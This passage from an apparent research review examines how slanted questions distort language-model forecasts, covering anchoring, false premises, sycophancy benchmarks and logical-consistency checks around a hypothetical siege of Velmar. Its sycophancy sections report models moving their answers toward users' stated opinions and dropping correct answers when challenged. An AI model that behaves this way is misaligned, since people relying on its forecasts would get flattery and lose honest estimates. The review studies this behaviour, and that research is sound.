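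The size of the effect doesn't carry over to geopolitical forecasts. In the tests, the correct legal category or diagnosis could be determined from the supplied text, but no document can establish who will hold a city next summer. As with yes/no answers, a small shift in probability can also cause a large fall in accuracy. The tests also used fairly small models and didn't let them reason or search.

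### Premises about the present and premises about the future

The researchers in all these studies knew whether each premise was true. A forecaster with search can often check a premise about the present, such as the one about the supply road at Velmar.

But being able to search doesn't guarantee that a model will correct a false premise. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions by searching small collections of invented documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and the share of trials in which its searches found evidence for the correct answer fell by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable drop. A false premise can therefore do harm both by narrowing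 the search and by affecting how the model uses what it finds.

Unlike a claim about past events, a premise about the future can't be checked against reports. Asked "When the city falls, will the army let civilians leave?", a forecaster can only estimate how likely the city is to fall and say whether its answer is conditional on the fall. Studies of false presuppositions can't show whether models do this, because a model could challenge every false claim about past events and still treat a likely defeat as certain.

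Many premises in questions about wars combine a claim about the present with a prediction. Reports can show that Velmar's defenders have lost two suburbs this week, but the word "collapsing" adds a prediction that the losses will continue. Phrases such as "the losing side" and "the coming blockade" also contain predictions. A model that finds reports of the lost suburbs may treat the whole premise as confirmed, although they support only the claim about the present. None of these studies tested premises of this kind.

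### The pull of a number

An asker can also put a figure in the question, like the retired general's 80%. Anchoring is the pull of such a number on a later estimate, as in the 1974 experiment with the wheel of fortune. To measure it, researchers ask the same question with a high number and with a low one, and compare the answers:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high number − median answer after the low number) / (high number − low number).

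Suppose a model's median forecast for Velmar is 0.51 when the question quotes a general who says 80%, and 0.36 when the general says 20%. The anchoring index is (0.51 − 0.36)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. An index of 0 means the general's number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the forecast moved as far as the number did. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

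Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions. In 60 of these, a model first said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated it. They ignored the sign of the anchoring index, so random variation alone would push the average above zero. They therefore counted a question as anchored only if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 32% of the questions and Mistral 7B on 63%.

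Each of the other 40 questions followed an irrelevant remark, such as one about the number a slot machine had stopped on. For these, the researchers counted a question as anchored if the remark changed the answer by more than 20% on average and the change was significant. The share of anchored questions ranged from 5% in the reasoning version of Qwen 3 to 68% in Llama 3.2 1B. Across all the questions, the share was between 22% and 61%, and it was lowest in the two reasoning models.

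Many forecasting questions resemble the higher-or-lower step. In "Will more than 2,500 people die in the siege by 30 June?", the asker can't remove the threshold because it is part of the resolution criteria. If the threshold pulls the model's estimate of the death toll toward it, the model's probability will be too low when the threshold is well below the likely toll and too high when it is well above. This is an inference from experiments that used known quantities and didn't ask for probabilities.

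Newer studies find that anchoring persists, but to very different degrees:

- In simulated price negotiations, a seller's opening figure influenced buyers less when the buyer was a reasoning model, according to *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025).
- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later. All of them shifted toward the number, as people do, although on four of five other biases they leaned the opposite way from people.
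- *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closely followed an error count stated in the prompt. Two Gemini models followed it much less, but they also missed many errors, so their low sensitivity doesn't show good judgement.
- GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly reacted to numbers that the prompt described as random, while Qwen3 8B had an index of about 0.95, as Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found for factual quantities.

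A high index is clearly an error when the number comes from a slot machine, but an index of 0.25 might be too low when the number comes from a general with a good record.

### What happens inside the model

An anchor could shift all of a model's answers or only produce an occasional odd one, and the difference matters for forecasting. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, calculated the probability that six small, older models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were modelled on the 1974 experiment, with a roulette wheel that stopped on a low or a high number. The higher number usually raised the average of the whole distribution. Averaging many answers to the same anchored question would therefore reduce the noise but not remove the anchoring.

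Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in a model the number in a question affects the answer. They copied internal signals from one run of the model into another and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the early layers. The researchers call the effect shallow, but they looked at only ten questions in one model.

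In a follow-up, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested two model families on 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, the model read a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a number or a meaningless row of Xs. The effect was again concentrated in earlier layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was strongest in the middle and later layers. Anchoring may therefore be "shallow" in Llama but not in general.

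Connections between the model's components explained the effect much better than individual components did. Out of a perfect score of 1, the best connection-based method scored 0.92 to 0.97, while its single-component equivalent scored 0.60 to 0.71. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers, and the connections found with one kind of number worked almost as well for the other. Low and high numbers therefore seem to pull estimates down and up through largely the same mechanism.

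Further training can change that mechanism. Owusu and colleagues took the connections that mattered most for low numbers in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen and tested them in the base version, where they explained 29% of the effect. The base version's own connections explained 92%. An internal fix that works in one version of a model might therefore fail in another.

Knowing the right answer also doesn't always protect a model from irrelevant numbers. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by two of them, in which confident models resisted such numbers even when wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when accurate. If the same holds for forecasts, a stray figure should have the most influence on questions such as the siege of Velmar, where a well-informed forecaster has good reason to be unsure.

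## Sycophancy evaluations and the asker's stated view

An asker can slant a question by saying what they expect, as in "I'm convinced Velmar is lost. Will the Eastern army control it on 30 June 2027?" If the forecast probability rises, the model may be sycophantic, meaning it shifts toward the user's view more than that view justifies as evidence. Nearly all tests for sycophancy have scored opinions, advice or factual answers. Only one of the studies below asked models to state probabilities, and only some of those probabilities were forecasts.

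### Deference to a person, a sentence or a premise

A forecast can rise after a remark like this for several reasons, and each needs its own comparison.

| Possible cause | Wordings to compare |
| --- | --- |
| The model agrees with any statement (acquiescence) | "Will the army control Velmar?" and "Will the army not control Velmar?" |
| The model takes a premise as fact | "Now that the defence is collapsing, will the army control Velmar?" and the neutral question |
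| The model treats an opinion as evidence | "Anna thinks the army will control Velmar. Will it?" and the neutral question |
| The model defers to the user (sycophancy) | "I think the army will control Velmar. Will it?" and the version with "Anna thinks" |

The last comparison isolates sycophancy best, because the two versions differ only in who holds the opinion. It can still understate sycophancy, since a user who mentions only Anna's opinion may seem to share it, and the model may already be deferring to the user in that version.

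Researchers also compare how a model responds to a statement ("Velmar will fall") and to a question ("Will Velmar fall?"). A difference in the responses shows that stating an outcome affects the model differently from asking about it, but it doesn't show whether the model is deferring to the speaker or agreeing with the sentence.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for all of these designs and others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, counted five main ways of measuring it, including giving the user an invented biography and asking "Are you sure?" None of the studies they reviewed checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. For tests without human judges, they recommend a more modest name, such as "response alignment".

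### "I believe" against "Anna believes"

BASIL, the framework by Atwell and colleagues, uses the comparison between a user and a third party. In its forecasting task, a model reads part of a real conversation, such as a negotiation or a dispute between Wikipedia editors. It then gives the probability that the conversation will end in a deal, a personal attack or some other stated outcome. In two other tasks, the model gives the probability that an action is moral or that people would find it socially acceptable.

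The model also receives a piece of evidence meant to make the outcome more likely, for example that both negotiators are willing to compromise. There are three conditions:

- Abstract: the prompt tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true.
- Third-party belief: a person with a randomly chosen first name believes that the outcome will happen because of the evidence.
- User belief: the same sentence begins with "I believe".

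The table shows the average shifts in log-odds, along with what the user's shift would do to a forecast of 0.50.

| Model | From abstract to third party | From third party to user | A forecast of 0.50 after the user's shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
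| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Every model moved significantly further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was not. In the two commercial models, however, the extra shift was only about 2 percentage points. The largest shift toward the user's opinion, 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, fell to 0.35 when the researchers sampled five answers to each question. In a small test on Llama 3.2 3B, replacing "believe" with the stronger "am pretty sure" raised that shift from 0.62 to 0.86.

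The GPT-4o mini results show why the third-party condition is needed. The model's answers rose by 0.40 between the abstract and user conditions. Comparing only those two conditions would make the whole rise look like sycophancy, although only 0.08 depended on the opinion being the user's. The rest isn't purely trust in opinions, because the third-party prompt adds an opinion and also changes how the evidence is presented. The abstract prompt presents the evidence as true, while the third-party prompt presents it as somebody's reason for a belief. Only the speaker changes between the third-party and user conditions.

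These averages combine all three tasks, so they don't show how far the forecasts alone moved.

### When deference brings a forecast closer to Bayes' rule

BASIL also measures whether the user's opinion moves a model's answers further from Bayes' rule. It collects three separate estimates from the model: the probability of the outcome without the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome will happen, and the probability of the evidence if it won't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome once it has the evidence.

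Suppose a model gives Velmar's fall a probability of 0.30. It thinks the army would cut the supply road with probability 0.60 if the city is going to fall and 0.20 if it isn't. Once the road is cut, the forecast should be

(0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.56.

If the model's forecast rises from 0.45 in the abstract condition to 0.55 after the user predicts the city's fall, deference has brought it closer to 0.56, whereas a rise from 0.65 to 0.75 would take it further away.

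Atwell and colleagues found that a user's opinion can make a model's answers more or less accurate. Across all cases, the opinion changed a model's typical error by between −0.03 and +0.06. Among the cases where the opinion raised the answer, the error grew by 0.03 to 0.21 if the answer had been too high and shrank by 0.09 to 0.36 if it had been too low. The direction of these changes is nearly guaranteed, since raising an answer that is already too high always increases the error. But the results also show that a model can defer to users a lot even when its average error barely changes.

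The Bayesian target includes the evidence but not the user's opinion, so even a justified response to the opinion counts as an error. A model can also follow Bayes' rule perfectly from a poor initial probability. The models' initial probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.296, worse than always answering 0.5.

After the researchers further trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that came closest to Bayes' rule, the extra shift toward a user's view, compared with a third party's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. The gap narrowed mainly because the shift toward the third party's view rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

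### How the asker states the view

The same opinion can affect a model's answers very differently depending on how the user words it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 wordings on 14 open models and about 42,000 trivia and science questions. Each model answered with no user opinion in the prompt, with a correct one and with a wrong one.

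The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the strongest effect, lowering average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28 when X was wrong. The next strongest wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the subject and lowered accuracy by 0.16. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" had the least effect. Among outside sources, which included friends, experts and articles, ChatGPT had the least influence.

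The "we" result may not be pure sycophancy. The prompt includes a statement of what "we" think, followed immediately by a question about what "we" think, so a model could reasonably repeat the stated answer. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

Whether users called themselves experts in the subject or said they had no expertise changed accuracy by at most 0.02. An expert's opinion should count for more, and the models did respond to experts other than the user, so this small difference shouldn't be read as resistance to authority. The third party in BASIL was a stranger with no credentials, so BASIL's results don't imply that a model will trust the user over a military general.

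When the asker stated a wrong opinion, models abandoned about 20% of the answers they had got right on their own, while a correct opinion led them to fix about 53% of those they had got wrong. The models were swayed most on hard questions. In geography, for example, wrong opinions led them to abandon 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions but 11% of those to the easiest. Forecasting questions are probably closer to the hardest group.

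In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared how sycophantically models reply to questions and to matching statements. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements. The statements differed in certainty, in whether they were affirmative or negative, and in whether they phrased the view as "I believe" or "the user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of those models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

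Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale. Part of this gap is built into the test, because a plain question expresses no view for the model to agree with. The comparisons among statements don't have this problem. "I believe" led to more sycophancy than a plain assertion, "I am convinced" led to slightly more than "I believe", and both had a stronger effect than attributing the same view to "the user".

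Forecasting prompts nearly always contain a question, so the main risk is a confident opinion placed in front of it. Rewriting "I'm convinced Velmar is lost" as "Is Velmar lost?" removes that opinion, and Dubois and colleagues found that having a model rewrite prompts this way reduced sycophancy. But their prompts were about hobbies, relationships and health, and they graded the tone and content of replies rather than probabilities.

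### Pushing a model in both directions

Another way to measure the effect of a stated view is to push the model first one way and then the other. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did this with moral disputes from Reddit, choices between two written answers, and contested yes/no questions. Their score is

S = log₁₀ [share of "yes" when pushed toward yes / share of "yes" when pushed away from yes],

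with a tiny constant added to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If a model says "yes" to 60% of questions in the first case and 30% in the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means that the push made no difference.

On the moral disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Pushes that expressed more certainty generally had more effect, and those worded as questions usually had the least. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes moved against the push. On contested questions, one strongly worded push gave a score of −0.97, meaning "yes" was about nine times less common when the user pushed toward it. Newer models in Parikh's study resisted "right?" in a similar way.

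The formula makes some results look more dramatic than they are. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition, which would be a ratio of almost a million. With 500 questions, the largest possible ratio between two non-zero shares is 500, or a score of 2.7. Mistral must therefore never have given the target answer when pushed away from it, and the size of its score depends on the formula's constant of 0.000001. A constant of 0.001 would have given a score of about 3.

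The score also depends on which answer the researchers count. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when pushed toward yes and 60% when pushed toward no, counting "yes" gives log₁₀(90/60), or 0.18, while counting "no" gives log₁₀(40/10), or 0.60. A difference in log-odds would be the same size for both answers, so it suits forecasts better.

SWAY doesn't test a third party's opinions, so it can't separate sycophancy from trust in opinions generally. Adding BASIL's comparison would solve this. Suppose a model forecasts Velmar's fall at 0.55 when the user expects the city to fall and 0.35 when the user expects it to hold, a difference of 0.82 in log-odds. When the same opinions come from Anna, a third party, the forecasts are 0.48 and 0.40, a difference of 0.33. The user's opinion therefore moves the forecast 0.49 more in log-odds than Anna's does. Taking these differences largely cancels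 out any general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

### When the asker wants reassurance

Unlike a plea for agreement, a stated opinion may contain information. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) presented the same material to nine open models in eight ways. One version was neutral, and another told the model to judge independently. The other six added confidence, doubt, a claim that other people agreed, distress, a request for reassurance, or an alternative view.

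Some of the material consisted of statements that contained the user's assumptions, for example about a partner's motives. In a check on part of the data, asking for reassurance raised the rate of agreement with these statements by 22 percentage points, and two paraphrases of the request raised it by an average of 20. Every version included the user's view, so the increase came from the request to have it confirmed. On moral disputes, asking for reassurance raised the share of verdicts in the user's favour by 15 points. Expressing distress raised that share by 5 points but had almost no effect on agreement with the statements.

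The study labels the model's answer to each version of an item as sycophantic or not, and its overall score is the share of pairs of versions with different labels. If the model is sycophantic in only one of the eight versions, 7 of the 28 pairs differ, and the score is 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.23 on the statements, slightly below the score for one differing answer per item. A model that is always sycophantic scores 0, as does one that never is, so Huang, Fu and Ren recommend also reporting how sycophantic the model is with the neutral prompt.

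The resident of Velmar who hopes the city will hold might well ask a model for reassurance. If that request changed the model's estimate of the probability that the city holds, the change would not be based on any information about the siege. The answers in this study were labels and advice rather than probabilities, so they don't show how large the change would be.

### Where the behaviour comes from

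The best-known explanation for sycophancy is that people reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several AI assistants and traced it partly to the human preference judgements that developers often use to train them. People tend to prefer replies that match their views. Cheng (2025) similarly found that participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

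But models can defer to a stated opinion before any of this training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models in five families, ranging from base models (which have learned only to predict text) to finished assistants. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without suggestions such as "I think the answer is B."

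The researchers measured how strongly the model favors its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds (the lead), and how much the suggestion reduces that lead (the push). An answer can switch to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Base models already moved toward suggestions, and they ranked sources much as the finished assistants did. Across ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, the two favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Later training made the initial answer's lead two to twenty times larger, so the finished assistants could change fewer answers even when a suggestion influenced them just as strongly.

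Counting changed answers can therefore hide a large shift in a forecast, as it did with yes/no answers. For example, a push of 2 lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.73.

Models shifted toward an answer even when the prompt mentioned it without endorsing it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A forecasting test should therefore include a prompt that mentions an outcome without predicting it.

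The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but finished assistants dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When the objection also named a wrong answer, models with later training switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. Most of these assistants gave up firm answers almost as readily as weak ones, which is a poor way for a forecaster to respond to evidence.

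Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, sycophancy was highest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and lower after the preference stage that followed. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose after every stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that most of the sycophancy is present before post-training and that later stages can raise or lower it.

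The questions on which a model gives way to the asker's stated view depend largely on its own training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, 90% of the questions that looked most vulnerable one training stage earlier were among the most vulnerable in the final model. For a sibling model built from the same base, the figure was 50%. A list of slanted questions that sway one model may therefore miss many that would sway another.

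Yao and colleagues mainly studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The effect was similar in larger versions of two of the model families, but the results may not hold for models that reason or search before forecasting.

### Political audits and the assumed asker

A model may adjust to an asker who has said nothing about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three political questionnaires. In some versions, a short introduction identified the user as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, they counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

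| Introduction | Share of answers closer to Democrats, across models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the study's main scale, the conservative introduction moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. The standard deviation across repeated answers was about one-fifth of the conservative shift. Introducing the user as an academic who studies AI made almost no difference.

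Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models assume by default that the asker is an academic who wants left-leaning answers. When asked to describe the likely asker, models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. On 30 very partisan questions without an introduction, models said 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. With the conservative introduction, that fell to 19%.

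This is suggestive, but a model that leans left might assume that the asker agrees with it. The two shifts also differ partly because a share that starts above 70% can fall much further than it can rise. And "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could sound like a request for a conservative's answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. A version of the prompt in which the user's neighbour is the Republican would help separate these explanations.

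The audit shows that leaving out the user's opinion doesn't make a prompt neutral. Formal resolution criteria probably suggest that the asker is a researcher or tournament organiser, while a worried resident's message suggests a different kind of asker. No one has tested whether this difference changes the forecast.

In the test closest to real conflicts, the asker's nationality had little consistent effect. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open models for legal analysis of invented crimes between real countries, such as Russia and Ukraine. The user was a law student from either the attacking or the attacked country. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on an index from −1 to +1, where positive scores mean that the analysis favoured the user's country. Only the largest Qwen model's score was statistically significant.

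The answers still changed a lot, but in both directions. In that Qwen model, 21% of answer pairs shifted toward the user's country and 9% shifted away. In other models, more of the shifts cancelled out. A user's nationality also reveals less about what they want to hear than "I'm convinced" does. The prompts supplied all the facts, which a forecaster would have to find or estimate.

Abboud and colleagues cite similar tests by AI companies, including evaluations of political even-handedness that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's evaluation compares a model's replies to paired prompts to check whether it treats competing political viewpoints alike. A model could pass by writing equally good arguments for both sides of a war and still change its forecast of who will win depending on which side the asker supports.

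### Few tests use probabilities of unresolved events

BASIL comes closest to measuring sycophancy in forecasts, but it used conversations that had already ended. Some come from public datasets released as early as 2017, so a model may have seen how they ended. The outcomes were also smaller and more private than a geopolitical event such as the fall of a city, and the model had no news to search.

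The other studies scored agreement, verdicts, correct answers or the quality of an analysis. These scores can show which wordings are risky, but not whether a confident user moves a forecast by 0.02 or 0.20. They also can't show how often the user is right, which matters because correct opinions made the models in the trivia study more accurate. To measure both, researchers would have to record forecasts on open questions, using prompts that include opinions on both sides from users and from third parties, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. None of these studies gave a model the opposing views of two people with a stake in a real war and compared the probabilities it gave each person.

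## Logical consistency tests of model forecasts

A forecast about a war may take years to score, but researchers can test a model sooner by asking it logically related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If a model gives 0.35 to the Eastern army controlling Velmar on 30 June and 0.80 to the army not controlling it, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whoever holds the city. Several of these tests used real forecasts, unlike most sycophancy evaluations, while others used claims about the present or classification tasks.

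### Why each question gets its own conversation

Paleka and colleagues take a forecasting question, such as one from Metaculus, and have GPT-4o write its opposite and a paraphrase, each with its own resolution criteria. They use another model call to reject pairs that lack the intended logical relationship. The forecaster then gets each version in a new conversation, much as it would if two people with opposite hopes for the same siege asked about it separately, without seeing each other's answers.

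The test is far easier when a model can see its earlier answers. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged the 2020 presidential election shortly before it took place. When people gave probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state, the total differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could always find the second probability in a pair by subtracting the first from 1. It also knew about the election, which was long over, although the prompt told it to answer as if the result were unknown. Even so, in 18.8% of its judgments about two results together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, it rated the combination as more likely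 than one of its parts.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested how asking questions in the same conversation affects consistency. They showed the open model GPT-OSS-120B a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping outcomes for the next day. The answers were slightly inconsistent when each question had its own conversation and almost perfectly consistent when all 14 were asked in one. A model that passes a consistency test within one conversation may therefore still give incompatible forecasts to two traders who ask separately.

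### The arbitrage metric

The negation check of Paleka and colleagues requires a complement gap of zero, and their paraphrase check requires F(P) = F(Q) when P and Q ask the same thing. To put these and eight other checks on one scale, they imagine an automated market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p receives ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)] dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. The violation, V, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a question and its opposite, it is

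V = −2 ln[√(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P))].

The two Velmar forecasts, 0.35 and 0.80, have a complement gap of 0.15. Their violation is

V = −2 ln[√(0.35 × 0.20) + √(0.65 × 0.80)] = −2 ln(0.2646 + 0.7211) ≈ 0.029.

The trader earns this by moving the price of the army controlling the city to 0.268 and the price of the army not controlling it to 0.732. If the army controls the city on 30 June, the trader loses $0.265 on the first and gains $0.294 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains $0.118 on the first and loses $0.089 on the second, so the profit is about 3 cents either way.

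Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite just reach that threshold. The violation for the Velmar pair is nearly three times the threshold.

When forecasts for an event and its opposite miss a total of 1 by a given amount, the violation is larger if the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 miss by 0.10, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair's violation is 0.057, almost six times as large. In that pair, the forecast of 0.01 for the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while the forecast of 0.89 implies odds of about 8 to 1. This sensitivity is useful for testing forecasts of rare disasters.

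The formula also covers paraphrases if 1 − F(Q) replaces F(not P). But the violation V has no sign. Forecasts of 0.35 for P and 0.80 for not P, which sum to 1.15, get the same V as forecasts of 0.65 and 0.20, which sum to 0.85. A researcher testing whether a model acquiesces therefore also needs the complement gap.

### Results for the models of 2024

The models Paleka and colleagues tested are now old. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks. The table shows its failure rates on questions from prediction platforms and on questions generated from news articles. It also shows how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score across all the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

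| Check | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second event given the first, and compares the result with the model's forecast that both will happen.

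o1-mini failed paraphrase checks about as often as negation checks, so the negation failures are weak evidence of a problem with reversed questions in particular. A model whose answers vary a lot from run to run would fail both. None of the ten checks repeats the identical question, so the results don't show how much of the inconsistency was noise.

Negation consistency tracked accuracy fairly well on one set of questions but was misleading on the other. The correlations rest on a small number of forecasters, and part of any positive correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

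The main advantage of these checks is that they work no matter how far away a question's resolution date is. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve by 2028, and a researcher could run the same kinds of checks today on forecasts of how a war will stand in two years.

### How much of the gap is noise?

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a similar test on a more recent forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had Claude Opus 4.7 write the opposite of each. A model then checked the logic of each pair, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 50 approved pairs they reviewed by hand.

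The reported average squared complement gap was 0.077 on questions from prediction markets and 0.016 on questions from regularly updated datasets, such as economic series. The square roots, 0.28 and 0.13, give a typical size for the gap. The forecaster was much less consistent on the market questions, which are more like geopolitical questions. The prompt asked for the probability before the reasons for and against it, so the result doesn't show whether listing both sides before answering would narrow the gap.

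Weighting the two sets equally, the squared gap was 0.0468 for single runs and 0.0112 when the researchers averaged ten runs of each question. Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. Suppose the squared gap consists of a persistent part, B, and a random part, N, which averaging ten independent runs cuts to a tenth:

B + N = 0.0468 and B + N/10 = 0.0112.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives N ≈ 0.040 and B ≈ 0.007, so noise made up about 85% of the squared gap on single runs. The persistent part corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.085, which is still large enough to matter.

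If the two questions contribute equally to the noise, a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.14, more than three times the 0.04 assumed for Velmar in the earlier example. A study that gives this forecaster each wording only once will mostly measure noise.

Reversing the question also seemed to make the forecasts less accurate. The Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. A perfectly consistent forecaster would score the same on both, because subtracting both the forecast and the outcome from 1 leaves the squared error unchanged. An error of 0.16 in an otherwise correct forecast would raise the score by about as much. The difference might reflect a weakness with negative questions, or the opposites Claude wrote might have been clumsier than the originals, which people had mostly written for a purpose.

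Noise explains much less when a question has more than two possible outcomes. The researchers also wrote groups of questions in which exactly one must resolve yes, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The totals were typically off by 0.47, and averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by only 21%. The squared error doesn't show whether the totals were too high, as support theory would predict for people. Someone who asks separately about the army controlling Velmar, the defenders holding it, and neither side having all of it should check that the probabilities add up to 1 before relying on any of them.

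### Irrelevant notes from the asker

Andrews and Sarkar tested stock return forecasts from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. For a question and its opposite, this is half the complement gap, so the Velmar pair would score 0.075. With 14 related questions, the bettor can look for the worst inconsistency among them.

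GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 the highest, 0.199. The Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini models fell in between. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, so an accuracy leaderboard would give little indication that consistency differed a hundredfold. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data.

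GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so its inconsistency wasn't mainly noise. GPT-5.1 was far noisier, probably in part because it searched the web on every run.

The experiment most relevant to slanted questions added a short note from the person asking. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent, some by about a factor of ten. The largest increases in inconsistency came from a hunch that the probability was around 70%, offered by someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, and from a remark about feeling optimistic. Notes mentioning anxiety about the stock, savings invested in the company, a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee also had significant effects.

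The hunch could widen the complement gap because the same note came with every question, including questions about opposite outcomes, which can't both have a probability of 70%. Suppose a model would give an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70 without the hunch, and the hunch moves each forecast a quarter of the way toward 0.70. The forecasts become 0.40 and 0.70, which sum to 1.10, so the complement gap rises from 0 to 0.10.

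Optimism is harder to judge because it might reflect some knowledge of the company. A forecaster could reasonably raise the probability of a gain and lower that of a loss by the same amount, which would keep the forecasts consistent. The inconsistency therefore shows that the model's adjustment was at least partly incoherent, but not how far any one forecast moved or in which direction.

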